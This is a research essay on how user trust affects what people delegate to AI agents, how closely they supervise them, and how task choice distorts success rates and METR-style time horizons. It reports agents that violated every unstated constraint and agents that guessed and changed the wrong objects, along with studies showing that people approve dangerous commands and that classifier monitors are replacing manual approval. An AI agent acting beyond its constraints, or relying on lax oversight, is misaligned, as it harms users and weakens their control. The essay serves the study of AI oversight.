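| Perplexity's two products | Different users | What each product can do |

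In the comparisons over time, the most serious alternative explanation to trust is that the models improved. A developer whose opinion of AI in general never changed could try each new model and give it whatever tasks it could handle. Her tasks would become harder because the models had improved, and her trust would only reflect that improvement. The effect on comparisons of success rates is much the same, since the better model still receives the harder work. But the cause matters for predicting what happens when trust doesn't match ability, as when a system is worse than its reputation.

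Timing can help separate the effect of trust from that of ability. After a better model appeared, developers at the companies in Cursor's study first sent more work of similar complexity, and moved to more complex work only after four to six weeks. If ability alone determined what people delegate, harder tasks should have followed quickly. Melas-Kyriazi attributes the delay to the time developers need to discover what a new model can do and the time firms need to reorganise their work. The developers' gradual discovery resembles how slowly people revised their beliefs in the experiment with the simulated assistant.

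The delay is the best evidence here that beliefs have an effect of their own, but some of the apparently slow response to older models could be a quick response to a newer one. Most of the growth in complex messages came in the last six weeks of the study, starting around the middle of February 2026, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 earlier that month.

Anthropic has also measured how long Claude Code works after a single instruction. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. It grew smoothly, without a jump at each new release, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic credits a mixture of growing trust, more ambitious tasks and steady product improvements. The smooth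 growth is limited evidence, however, because a sudden improvement in ability would also appear as a gradual change in use if people switched to the new model over several weeks.

Product changes can alter the size of a task directly. Microsoft's *AI at work* describes how the unit of work in programming grew from a single line, which GitHub Copilot suggested as the developer typed, to a feature that an agent drafts from a description. A programmer who has only the first kind of tool cannot hand over a feature, however much she trusts the tool. Perplexity's comparison has the same limitation. People may trust Search completely and still not ask it to carry out a project, because it only answers questions.

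During the months that Johnston and colleagues studied, OpenAI launched desktop apps for Codex and opened it to free accounts. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not developers. Codex requests became longer despite this influx, whereas an influx of new users on Claude.ai coincided with simpler tasks. But the researchers did not report the trend separately for people who had been using Codex all along, so it is unclear how much of it came from individuals changing their habits.

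Employers can also change what people delegate to an AI system without first changing how much they trust it. In spring 2026, Codex's share of the text AI generated for OpenAI staff in functions such as law and recruiting rose from about 20% to 75% within a month. The company was running training sessions and encouraging every department to use Codex at the time. The training may have increased people's trust, but some may have used Codex only because their employer wanted them to.

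### Beliefs and use in the same data

A survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026 comes closest to measuring trust directly. About 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Anthropic linked each person's answer to a sample of up to 20 of their sessions. People who gave higher estimates also let Claude complete a larger share of tasks with little input, and used Claude Code for more of their sessions.

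The link is based on what people actually did, and it fits the findings of Chiatti and colleagues and of Wheeler and colleagues, who asked people what they would delegate. It doesn't establish whether trust or delegation came first. Anthropic points out that people who already believe in AI may be more willing to hand over whole tasks, but that doing so also teaches people what AI can do. Both could be true, in which case trust and delegation would reinforce each other, as Lee and See described for factory operators.

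The survey also does not show whether people with more faith in AI give it harder work, because Anthropic compared respondents' beliefs with how they delegated, not with how difficult the tasks were. People with more faith in AI could even give it easier work. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates of the share of their work AI could do that were about 10 percentage points lower than those of respondents in their first year. A junior employee with routine duties may be right that AI could do most of them, and would then hand over easier tasks than a sceptical senior colleague.

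## How trust changes instructions and supervision

People who trust an AI system may give it harder tasks, and they may also leave more to it by explaining less of what they want and watching the work less closely. Records from coding agents show that people individually approve fewer actions as they gain experience. But there is hardly any evidence that trust makes instructions vaguer, although there is plenty that vague instructions cause failures.

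### What happens when details are missing

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a folder. One version contained everything an agent needed to know. In the others, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files the agent must not open) were ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The table gives average results from 20,160 runs.

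| What was unclear | Finished the task | Finished it within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish when they lacked a clear goal or context. When they weren't told the constraints, they finished as often as before but violated them every time. Grading agents on constraints they were never given is harsh, but the same omission happens at work when a manager forgets to mention that a database is off limits.

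The agents had only five minutes for each task, and nobody answered their questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about them.

Unclear instructions also changed which models did best. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions, but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on average when something was unclear. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came last with complete instructions and first when the goal was missing.

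*LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removed details from tasks that three leading models had each completed at least once in three attempts. The share of tasks these models could complete fell from 100% to between 45% and 61% with one detail removed, and to between 39% and 44% with two removed. A typical omission would probably do less harm, since the researchers chose half of the altered tasks because agents always failed them without the missing detail. The starting figure is 100% because the researchers chose only tasks the models had already completed, and some of these might have failed on a second try with nothing removed.

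When Pu and colleagues let the agents question a simulated user, success rose by 13 to 24 points on tasks missing one detail and by 29 to 42 points on tasks missing two. Older models seldom asked. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, which asked about missing details only when the prompt told them to, although asking improved their results by up to 74%. Newer agents do ask in ordinary use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

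An agent that doesn't ask about an unclear instruction has to guess what it means. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, and let them act without asking permission. The researchers made the instructions less clear while keeping the correct action the same. When the instruction named the exact object to change, agents changed the right thing and nothing else in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase that could fit several objects, such as "the old one", they did so in only 8.6%. They still acted in about 60% of runs, compared with about 71% when the object was clear. Two of the three models were small, so the strongest agents may guess less often or more accurately.

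Even careful authors leave gaps in their instructions. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, classifies 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark as underspecified, although the benchmark's authors had reviewed the prompts. Two of these prompts had two sensible readings. Every audited attempt at these two tasks passed the official tests but would have failed a test based on the reference solution's reading. On tasks like these, a recorded failure may mean only that the person who judged the work read the prompt differently.

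### Whether trust makes instructions vaguer

In these experiments, the researchers decided which details to leave out, so the results measure how much vague instructions reduce performance, not how often people write them. No study seems to have tested whether trust makes people's instructions vaguer.

The closest evidence concerns mistaken beliefs about what a model can do. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study of programming by conversation with an AI, describes earlier research by O'Brien and colleagues, who found that users routinely send underspecified prompts. It also describes an analysis by Najem and colleagues of 500 programming sessions, in which people often assumed that a model could open web addresses or remember past sessions. Someone who believes an assistant remembers last week's conversation has an obvious reason not to repeat what she said in it, but she could hold that mistaken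 belief without thinking the assistant especially competent.

Experience may instead teach people to write better prompts. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 28 students trusted GitHub Copilot more after extended use. When explaining why their trust had changed, 18%, or only about five students, mentioned that its results depend on the quality of the prompt. Their own prompts may not have reflected this.

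Usage records also show that people can delegate a lot without being vague. In the 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Leaving execution to Claude makes a task underspecified only if those choices affect whether the result is acceptable. A user who describes exactly what a report must contain may not care which programming language Claude uses to produce it.

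Claude took about 12 actions and wrote about 3,200 words per prompt for users it rated as experts in the task, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Experts also gave more precise directions, so longer stretches of work don't have to come from vaguer requests. However, the link between expertise and precision is partly built into the study, because Claude used precise directions as one sign of expertise.

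Much of the gap between experts and novices also reflects differences other than expertise. Before adjustment, the number of actions was 140% higher for experts than for novices. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the model and the month, each step up the five-level expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over four steps. Looser direction can also lead to long stretches of work. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when users kept control of execution.

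Instructions could become less complete simply because tasks get bigger. Suppose a user remembers to mention each essential detail 95% of the time. Her description of a task with five such details will be complete 77% of the time (0.95⁵), but with twenty details this falls to 36% (0.95²⁰). A system that receives larger tasks would therefore receive incomplete instructions more often, even from people who write as carefully as before.

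An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving all participants the same task and the same assistant, but telling half of them that the assistant has an excellent record. If trust makes people give vaguer instructions, that half should leave out more important details.

### Approvals and interruptions

The evidence on supervision is better because coding agents keep records of it. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full auto-approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

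Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but experienced users could interrupt more often without watching more closely. Anthropic notes that they may bring harder tasks, which need more input. Longer turns would also raise the interruption rate, because they give the user more chances to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption per action stayed the same, turns with about 1.8 times as many actions would raise the rate from 5% to 9%.

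The rise in auto-approval has other possible explanations. Manual approval was the default, so some new users may have wanted auto-approval from the start but taken time to find the setting. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and published the study the following February. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. These heavy users may always have been more willing than most to let Claude act without manual approval.

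Anthropic's staff let Claude work more independently during 2025. Anthropic found that between February and August, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 in an average transcript, while the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Over the next four months, the number of times people intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled, as judged by Claude itself. The drop in interventions may reflect growing trust, but better models also need less correcting.

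Harder work also seems to get less supervision per action. Anthropic studied developers who build on Claude through its API and found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because the classifier used to detect involvement produced some false positives. One reason for the difference is that approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds. A trusted system that receives more complex tasks could therefore get less supervision per action even if nobody decides to check it less.

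On the chat service Claude.ai, by contrast, Anthropic found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task with a single instruction, and more likely to work on it with Claude over several exchanges. When Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow task, the longer-term users' conversations succeeded about 3 percentage points more often. These users may have learned that going back and forth gives better results.

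However, the long-standing users were self-selected, and the conversations left on Claude.ai may be more collaborative because coding work moved to Claude Code. The pattern is still a good reason not to assume that experience always leads people to delegate more.

People can give fewer approvals without spending less time supervising. Engineers surveyed for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) said they put less effort into writing code and more into supervising what the AI wrote. One Anthropic engineer estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted to reviewing and revising code. In most of the real sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it. When the agent writes all of the code, the person only gives instructions and checks the work.

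People differ in how much they check an AI system's work. *Vibe coding* (2025) describes a developer who barely looked at code before accepting it and whose trust grew with each success, but it also finds that trust usually depends on continued review.

Companies are also changing supervision directly. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Cursor has a similar feature, which interrupts the user in only about 7% of the chats that use it. Once automatic review is the default, the absence of manual approvals no longer indicates that a user trusts the system.

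### How well people check

Even when people approve each action, they may not read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

People who check carefully can still have a high approval rate. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a person who read every request attentively would still approve 99.9% of them. Plans also differ from other requests because they contain the decisions that users mostly keep for themselves. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, even if she found no mistake in it. To find out how carefully people check, researchers need to know which requests deserved rejection.

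Anthropic arranged such a test with 1,053 paid testers. A research company recruited them, and they knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Just 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command.

Testers rejected the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Testers who rush through requests reach their fiftieth sooner, so careless testers may have been overrepresented among those who saw the command late. Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the timing at random.

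The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose own files are at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have had the opposite effect. Anthropic published the experiment, along with a comparison of harm in real sessions, to justify making auto mode the default. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the experiment. For these reasons, the share of dangerous commands that developers catch may differ from 13.6%, but there is less reason to doubt that people miss many of them, since even a rate three times as high would leave most undetected.

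Psychologists described this behaviour long before coding agents existed. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on how people supervise automatic systems, including those in aircraft cockpits. Automation complacency means monitoring a machine too little and so missing its failures. It occurs mainly when other work competes for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it.

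Anthropic's testers were in this position, since they had a programming job to finish and requests kept interrupting them. Parasuraman and Manzey also describe experiments in which people missed more failures when a machine had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. If AI agents have the same effect, users would check a better system less carefully and be more likely to miss its remaining failures.

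The tester experiment doesn't show that trust was the cause, because Anthropic did not report how much the testers trusted Claude. People may click through requests because they believe the agent is safe, because they want to finish, or because they don't understand the command. The last reason may become more common. Some of Anthropic's engineers worried that delegating so much would erode the skills they need to supervise Claude.

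### Failures that nobody records

Weak checking affects a system's record because people can only record the failures they notice:

recorded failure rate = actual failure rate × share of failures noticed

Suppose people check one system closely and another, which they trust more, only lightly.

| | Actual failure rate | Share of failures noticed | Recorded failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely checked system | 10% | 80% | 8% |
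| Lightly checked system | 15% | 40% | 6% |

The lightly checked system fails 50% more often than the other system but has the better record. Its record would look worse only if its users noticed more than 53% of its failures.

This distortion can offset the one caused by harder tasks. In the earlier invented example, assistant A failed on 18 of its hundred tasks and assistant B failed on 33, because B had most of the hard ones. If the staff noticed 80% of A's failures and 40% of B's, they would record about 14 for A and 13 for B. B would correctly rank slightly ahead, but only because the two errors roughly cancelled out. A small change in either error could reverse the ranking.

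Light checking is especially likely to miss the failures that vague instructions cause. When Huang and colleagues left out the constraints, agents still finished 77.5% of tasks, so a user who checked only for completion would record that as the success rate instead of zero. A person who forgot to mention a rule may not think to check whether the agent followed it. Similarly, 11 of the professionals whom Ma and colleagues observed built a circular model, and none of them noticed.

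Supervision can also change the outcome, because people repair some of the faults they find. How supervision affects the record depends on what the record counts. Suppose an assistant's first drafts contain a serious fault in 20 of 100 tasks. A careful reviewer catches 16 and has them fixed, while a hurried reviewer catches 8. Users later discover half of the faults that remain.

| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
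|---|---|---|
| Drafts sent back | 16 | 8 |
| Faults left in the finished work | 4 | 12 |
| Faults that users later discover | 2 | 6 |

The assistant appears to fail twice as often under the careful reviewer if the firm counts rejected drafts, but three times as often under the hurried reviewer if it counts faults that users report. Acceptance rates for pull requests resemble the count of rejected drafts, and reports of bugs or accidents resemble the count of user-reported faults. Less supervision can therefore raise a trusted system's acceptance rate while making the software it produces worse.

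## How task choice distorts success rates

The simplest measure of an AI system is the share of its tasks that it completes successfully, and this share depends on who chose the tasks. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan set out the problem formally in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They compare a model's score on a benchmark with its score in use:

benchmark score = sum over all questions x of p(x) × t(x, f)

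score in use = sum over all questions x of h(x|f) × t(x, f)

Here f is the model, and t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The weight p(x) is question x's share of the benchmark, which is the same for every model. The weight h(x|f) is question x's share of the questions people give to model f. Improving a model raises t for some questions. It may also change h, because people who expect more of a model ask it different things. A benchmark leaves out this change in h.

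### When the better model scores worse

If one model correctly answers every question that a weaker model does, and some others too, no benchmark can rank it below the weaker model. But it can still have a lower success rate in use, where people may ask the two models different questions. Vafa and colleagues prove this with an extreme case. If people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the better model scores 0% and the weaker one 100%. This is possible for any such pair of models, unless the better one never fails or the weaker one never succeeds.

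The proof shows only that a reversal is possible, since nobody assigns questions this way. The paper also has a more natural example. Two models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user works out that the weaker model can do only arithmetic and gives it only arithmetic questions, so it scores 100%. She sees the stronger model solve multivariable problems, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. If she has ten of each, it scores 67%.

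The stronger model answers 20 of a user's questions correctly, compared with 10 for the weaker one, but it also gives her 10 wrong answers. Whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. She gains ten solved problems if she can recognize the wrong answers and ignore them, but if she uses one to build a bridge, she would have been better off with the weaker model, which could only do arithmetic.

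This case is more extreme than Simpson's paradox, in which both systems receive some tasks of each kind. The weaker model here never receives a calculus question, so its record contains nothing to compare with the stronger model's failures.

### What people infer from one answer

The user's mistake was to generalise from one kind of question to another. Vafa and colleagues formally define the human generalization function, which describes how strongly a person who has seen the model's answer to one question believes it will answer another correctly. In their account, people then give the model the questions for which this belief is strong enough.

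To measure it, they asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, one covering school and professional subjects and the other mostly reasoning puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers focused on pairs that were likely to. They collected 18,972 responses.

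People generalised in fairly consistent ways. BERT, a small language model trained to predict whether a person's belief would change, scored 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. A simpler method that used only whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60. BERT predicted a change of belief in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This fits the earlier finding that one silly mistake can put people off giving an AI harder work.

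After seeing a model calculate an economic quantity correctly, respondents became more confident that it could do plain arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked the positions of football players through a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, respondents predicted other people's answers better than a language model's. These results fit Dreyfuss and Raux's point that people expect AI to find the same things hard as humans do.

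### The finding on costly mistakes

Vafa and colleagues then asked whether people's beliefs matched what eight models could do. A model scored higher the more confident people would be on questions it got right, and the more doubtful they would be on questions it got wrong. The researchers raised the weight on wrong answers to represent users who need to be 90%, 95% or 99% sure before relying on a model. The table gives scores for three of the eight models.

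| Model | Relies on it at 50% | At 90% | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score when mistakes mattered little and the worst when users needed 99% certainty. The paper concludes that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them when mistakes matter a lot.

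The evidence for this is thin. At the 99% level, the models' scores range only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with no margins of error. The scores also rely on BERT's predictions of what people would think, rather than on what people reported about these models.

At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people would be, on average, about the questions a model gets wrong, rather than on how often the model succeeds in use. A model gets hardly any credit for making fewer mistakes. If people were equally confident about every question, a model that got 10 out of 100 wrong would score about the same as one that got 20 wrong, though it would fail half as often. GPT-4's low score therefore means that people would have been slightly worse at foreseeing its mistakes. GPT-4 could still have had the highest success rate on the questions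 they chose.

The models are also old, since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and current ones are far more capable. People may now foresee AI mistakes better after years of practice, or worse if the remaining mistakes are less obvious. No one seems to have repeated the test with newer models. The 2026 experiment on belief updating found that people's opinions of an assistant still carried over between unrelated tasks, but its assistant gave scripted answers.

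### A success rate that stays at 75%

A reversal doesn't require users to misjudge anything as badly as the calculus user did. Even well-informed users can make a large improvement disappear from the record. Suppose a user has equally many tasks at every level of difficulty d, and a system of ability a completes a task with probability

success = 1 − d/(2a)

The easiest tasks always succeed, tasks whose difficulty d equals the system's ability a succeed half the time, and tasks at d = 2a always fail. The user knows these odds and delegates every task with at least a 50% chance of success, which means every task up to d = a. The average difficulty of the tasks she delegates is a/2, so her average success rate is 1 − (a/2)/(2a), or 75%. Because a cancels out, she sees the same success rate with a weak system as with a strong one.

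The table shows what happens when ability doubles from 2 to 4, if she has 100 tasks for each unit of difficulty.

| Ability | Hardest task delegated | Success rate | Tasks completed | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 150 | 50 |
| 4 | 2 | 87.5% | 175 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 75% | 300 | 100 |
| 4 | 6 | 62.5% | 375 | 225 |

On her old tasks, the new system succeeds 87.5% of the time. When she delegates tasks up to the new 50% point, the rate returns to 75%, although the system completes twice as many tasks as the old one did. If she overestimates it and delegates up to d = 6, where the chance of success is only 25%, the rate falls to 62.5%. The new system's success rate is then lower than the old one's, even though it completes more tasks than before.

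The success rate reflects how cautious the user is. A user who delegates only tasks with at least a chance c of success will see an average success rate of (1 + c)/2, whatever the system's ability. If she requires at least an 80% chance, she will see a rate of 90%. A company could therefore find a success rate of 90% in a cautious department and 75% in a bold one without learning which had the better system.

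The success rate depends on her beliefs about the system as well as her caution. If she delegates every task she thinks it has at least a 50% chance of completing, the rate depends only on the ratio between the ability she believes it has and its actual ability. The rate falls if she overestimates the system and rises if she underestimates it. If users are slow to recognize that a new model is better, as they seem to have been at the companies in Cursor's study, the rate would first jump to 87.5% and then fall back to 75% as they learned what the model could do. Someone watching the chart might conclude that the company had quietly made the model worse.

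The exact cancellation depends on the invented numbers, especially the assumption that the user always has harder tasks to delegate. If nothing in her job were harder than d = 3, she would delegate everything to the system of ability 4 and see a success rate of 81%. The rate should therefore rise as systems improve for people with routine work, but it may not for those who always have harder problems to solve, such as researchers.

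### Success at tasks of a given length

The best figures are for AI researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers delegated more long and high-level tasks to coding agents over the year. It also groups their tasks by how long each would take a person. From January to July, success generally rose within several of these groups, so the agents were improving at tasks of similar length while the mix of tasks shifted.

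OpenAI published newer figures in November, which count only tasks that agents finished without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they rose as follows:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The overall success rate would have risen however researchers had divided their tasks between these two bands. Even if they had delegated only the shorter tasks in March and only the longer ones in October, it would have risen from 23% to 35%. A move from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of several hours could still have hidden the improvement, because very short tasks presumably succeed much more often.

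Success rates also depend on the type of task, not only its length. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. At those rates, moving a tenth of all tasks from monitoring to coding would lower the overall rate by more than five percentage points. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so even the figures within each band do not isolate changes in ability.

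### Time horizons

In the threshold example, *a* is the difficulty at which the system succeeds half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures something very similar. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. METR gives each model a fixed set of mostly software tasks, so users' choices don't affect the result.

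Anthropic calculated a comparable figure from real use, with conversations from November 2025 that mostly involved its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results for the same model were far apart:

| Source of the tasks | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|
| METR's fixed tasks | About 2 hours |
| Claude's API | About 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai | About 19 hours |

None of these figures describes what AI can do now. A year later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that models' abilities in AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) estimates 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026, at a stricter success rate of 80%. That estimate comes from converting scores on a general index of AI capability into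 METR's units, not from a METR measurement. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are still useful because they come from one model measured in three ways.

The gap between METR's 2 hours and the API's 3.5 hours may mean little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time hardly changed, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size could explain the API figure, which is 1.75 times METR's, but not the Claude.ai figure, which is more than nine times METR's.

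The gap also doesn't look like an artifact of the time scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time a task takes humans increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the figures for Sonnet 4.5 are all above 30 minutes, where tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI.

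### Why use gives a longer horizon

Anthropic points out that people bring Claude tasks they are more confident it can do. This affects the horizon even though the analysis accounts for task length, because tasks of the same length differ in other ways. Suppose half of all ten-hour tasks suit Claude, which succeeds at 80% of them, and half don't, with a success rate of 10%. A benchmark that sampled both kinds equally would record a 45% success rate. If nine in ten of the ten-hour tasks users brought were suitable, the rate in use would be 73%. The benchmark would then put Claude's horizon below ten hours, while the usage data would put it above ten.

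This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one in the threshold example, and both can occur at once. Growing trust can lead users to bring longer tasks, which lowers the overall success rate, while choosing carefully among tasks of each length raises the rate at that length. Careful choice might also explain why success on Claude.ai depended so little on complexity. Anthropic found that Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that required a college degree and 70% of those that required less than a high-school education. If users bring a task only when they think it will probably work, the success rate will be similar at every level of difficulty.

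Users can also help Claude by splitting a long task into steps and correcting mistakes along the way, whereas a benchmark normally leaves the model to work alone. If a job has ten steps and Claude gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete all ten about 35% of the time. If a user notices every failed step and asks for one more attempt, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to about 90%. A horizon calculated from these conversations therefore measures what Claude and its user can do together.

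The grading differs too. METR mostly relies on automatic scoring, while Anthropic had Claude judge from each conversation whether the task had succeeded and how long a person would have taken. Anthropic tested the accuracy of these estimates, but Claude could not see what happened after a conversation ended, such as whether a program crashed the next day.

Small errors in grading can change the horizon a lot because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the success rates for different kinds of task and took the horizon to be the task length at which the line reached 50%. Suppose the line starts at 69% and drops by one percentage point per hour, so the horizon is 19 hours. If Claude had wrongly passed five tasks in every hundred, the correct line would start at 64% and the horizon would be 14 hours. If the line started at 69% but success really dropped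 by two points per hour, the horizon would be nine and a half hours.

Automatic scoring can overstate success, because code that passes its tests may still be too messy to use. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's guide to the measure, reports that agents do substantially worse when a judge looks at their work as a whole. METR's figure could therefore also be too high as a guide to finished work, and a lower figure would widen the gap with Claude.ai.

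Users chose the tasks on both the API and Claude.ai, and Claude graded both, so choice and grading can explain the gap between 3.5 and 19 hours only if they worked differently on the two. Correction by users is a more plausible explanation. People on Claude.ai talk to the model and can correct it, while much of the API traffic comes from businesses' automated processes, where there may be nobody to notice a mistake. But Anthropic describes the API tasks as typically more challenging, and the data cannot separate the effect of correction from the effect of harder tasks.

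### Use can also give a shorter horizon

For Sonnet 4.5, use on Claude.ai gave a time horizon (the task length at which the success rate is 50%) about ten times longer than METR's. In OpenAI's figures for October, by contrast, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so their horizon was probably around two or three hours. Benchmark results imply much longer horizons for the newest models.

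Naam calculated that, at a success rate of 80%, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as a similar figure from Google. He concludes that AI is far less capable at real work than the benchmarks suggest. The benchmark horizons were again converted from index scores, not measured directly. Critics have also suggested that some of the companies' real tasks were impossible.

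Real research is messier than a benchmark, which probably explains some of the gap. Different counting rules also explain some of it. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first part of the year had involved at least one human intervention, and the later figures exclude such successes. On Claude.ai, a task that succeeded after several corrections still counts as a success.

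The researchers' choice of tasks may also matter. Many of them run four or more agents at the same time, so a failed attempt wastes little besides computing time. They can sensibly delegate a task with a 20% chance of success, which an ordinary Claude.ai user who has to sit through the conversation might not bother with. By the formula in the threshold example, a person who delegates tasks with at least a 20% chance of success will see an average success rate of 60%, while one who requires at least 80% will see 90%. No one has measured these thresholds at either company, so it is unclear how much of the gap they explain.

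### Pull requests sorted by type

Pull requests from coding agents allow a more direct check, because researchers can compare the agents' acceptance rates both overall and by type of task. In the data Pinna and colleagues analysed, overall acceptance rates were 77.9% for Codex, 74.5% for Cursor, 71.9% for Claude Code, 68.0% for Copilot and 61.6% for Devin.

Separating the types changes some of these rankings. Besides Claude Code's lead on new features and documentation, Cursor comes first on tests, with 77.8%. Devin also beats Codex on tests, by 64.7% to 59.6%, although it is 16 points behind overall. Codex keeps its lead on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, and on bug fixes. (The paper's abstract names Cursor as the strongest on fixes, at 80.4%, but the detailed results give Codex 83.0%.)

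Few of the changes are reliable. Pinna and colleagues made 64 comparisons between pairs of agents on the same type of task, and only six differences were significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In all six, the agent that did better on the task type also had the higher overall rate. Devin's lead over Codex on tests was not one of the six and could be due to chance.

The mix of task types was also too similar across agents to affect their overall success rates much. New features and bug fixes, which maintainers accepted about 66% of the time, made up between 57% and 75% of each agent's work. If every agent had been equally good at each type of task, their overall rates would have differed by only about two percentage points because of the mix. Codex and Devin differed by 16 points, mostly because maintainers accepted only 45.6% of Devin's bug fixes. Differences in mix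 this small could change the ranking only of agents with nearly equal rates.

The same goes for Devin's improvement. Its acceptance rate rose from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks, while the share of its work spent on new features grew by 9.8 percentage points. Even if that whole increase had replaced documentation, the shift would have lowered Devin's acceptance rate by less than two points.

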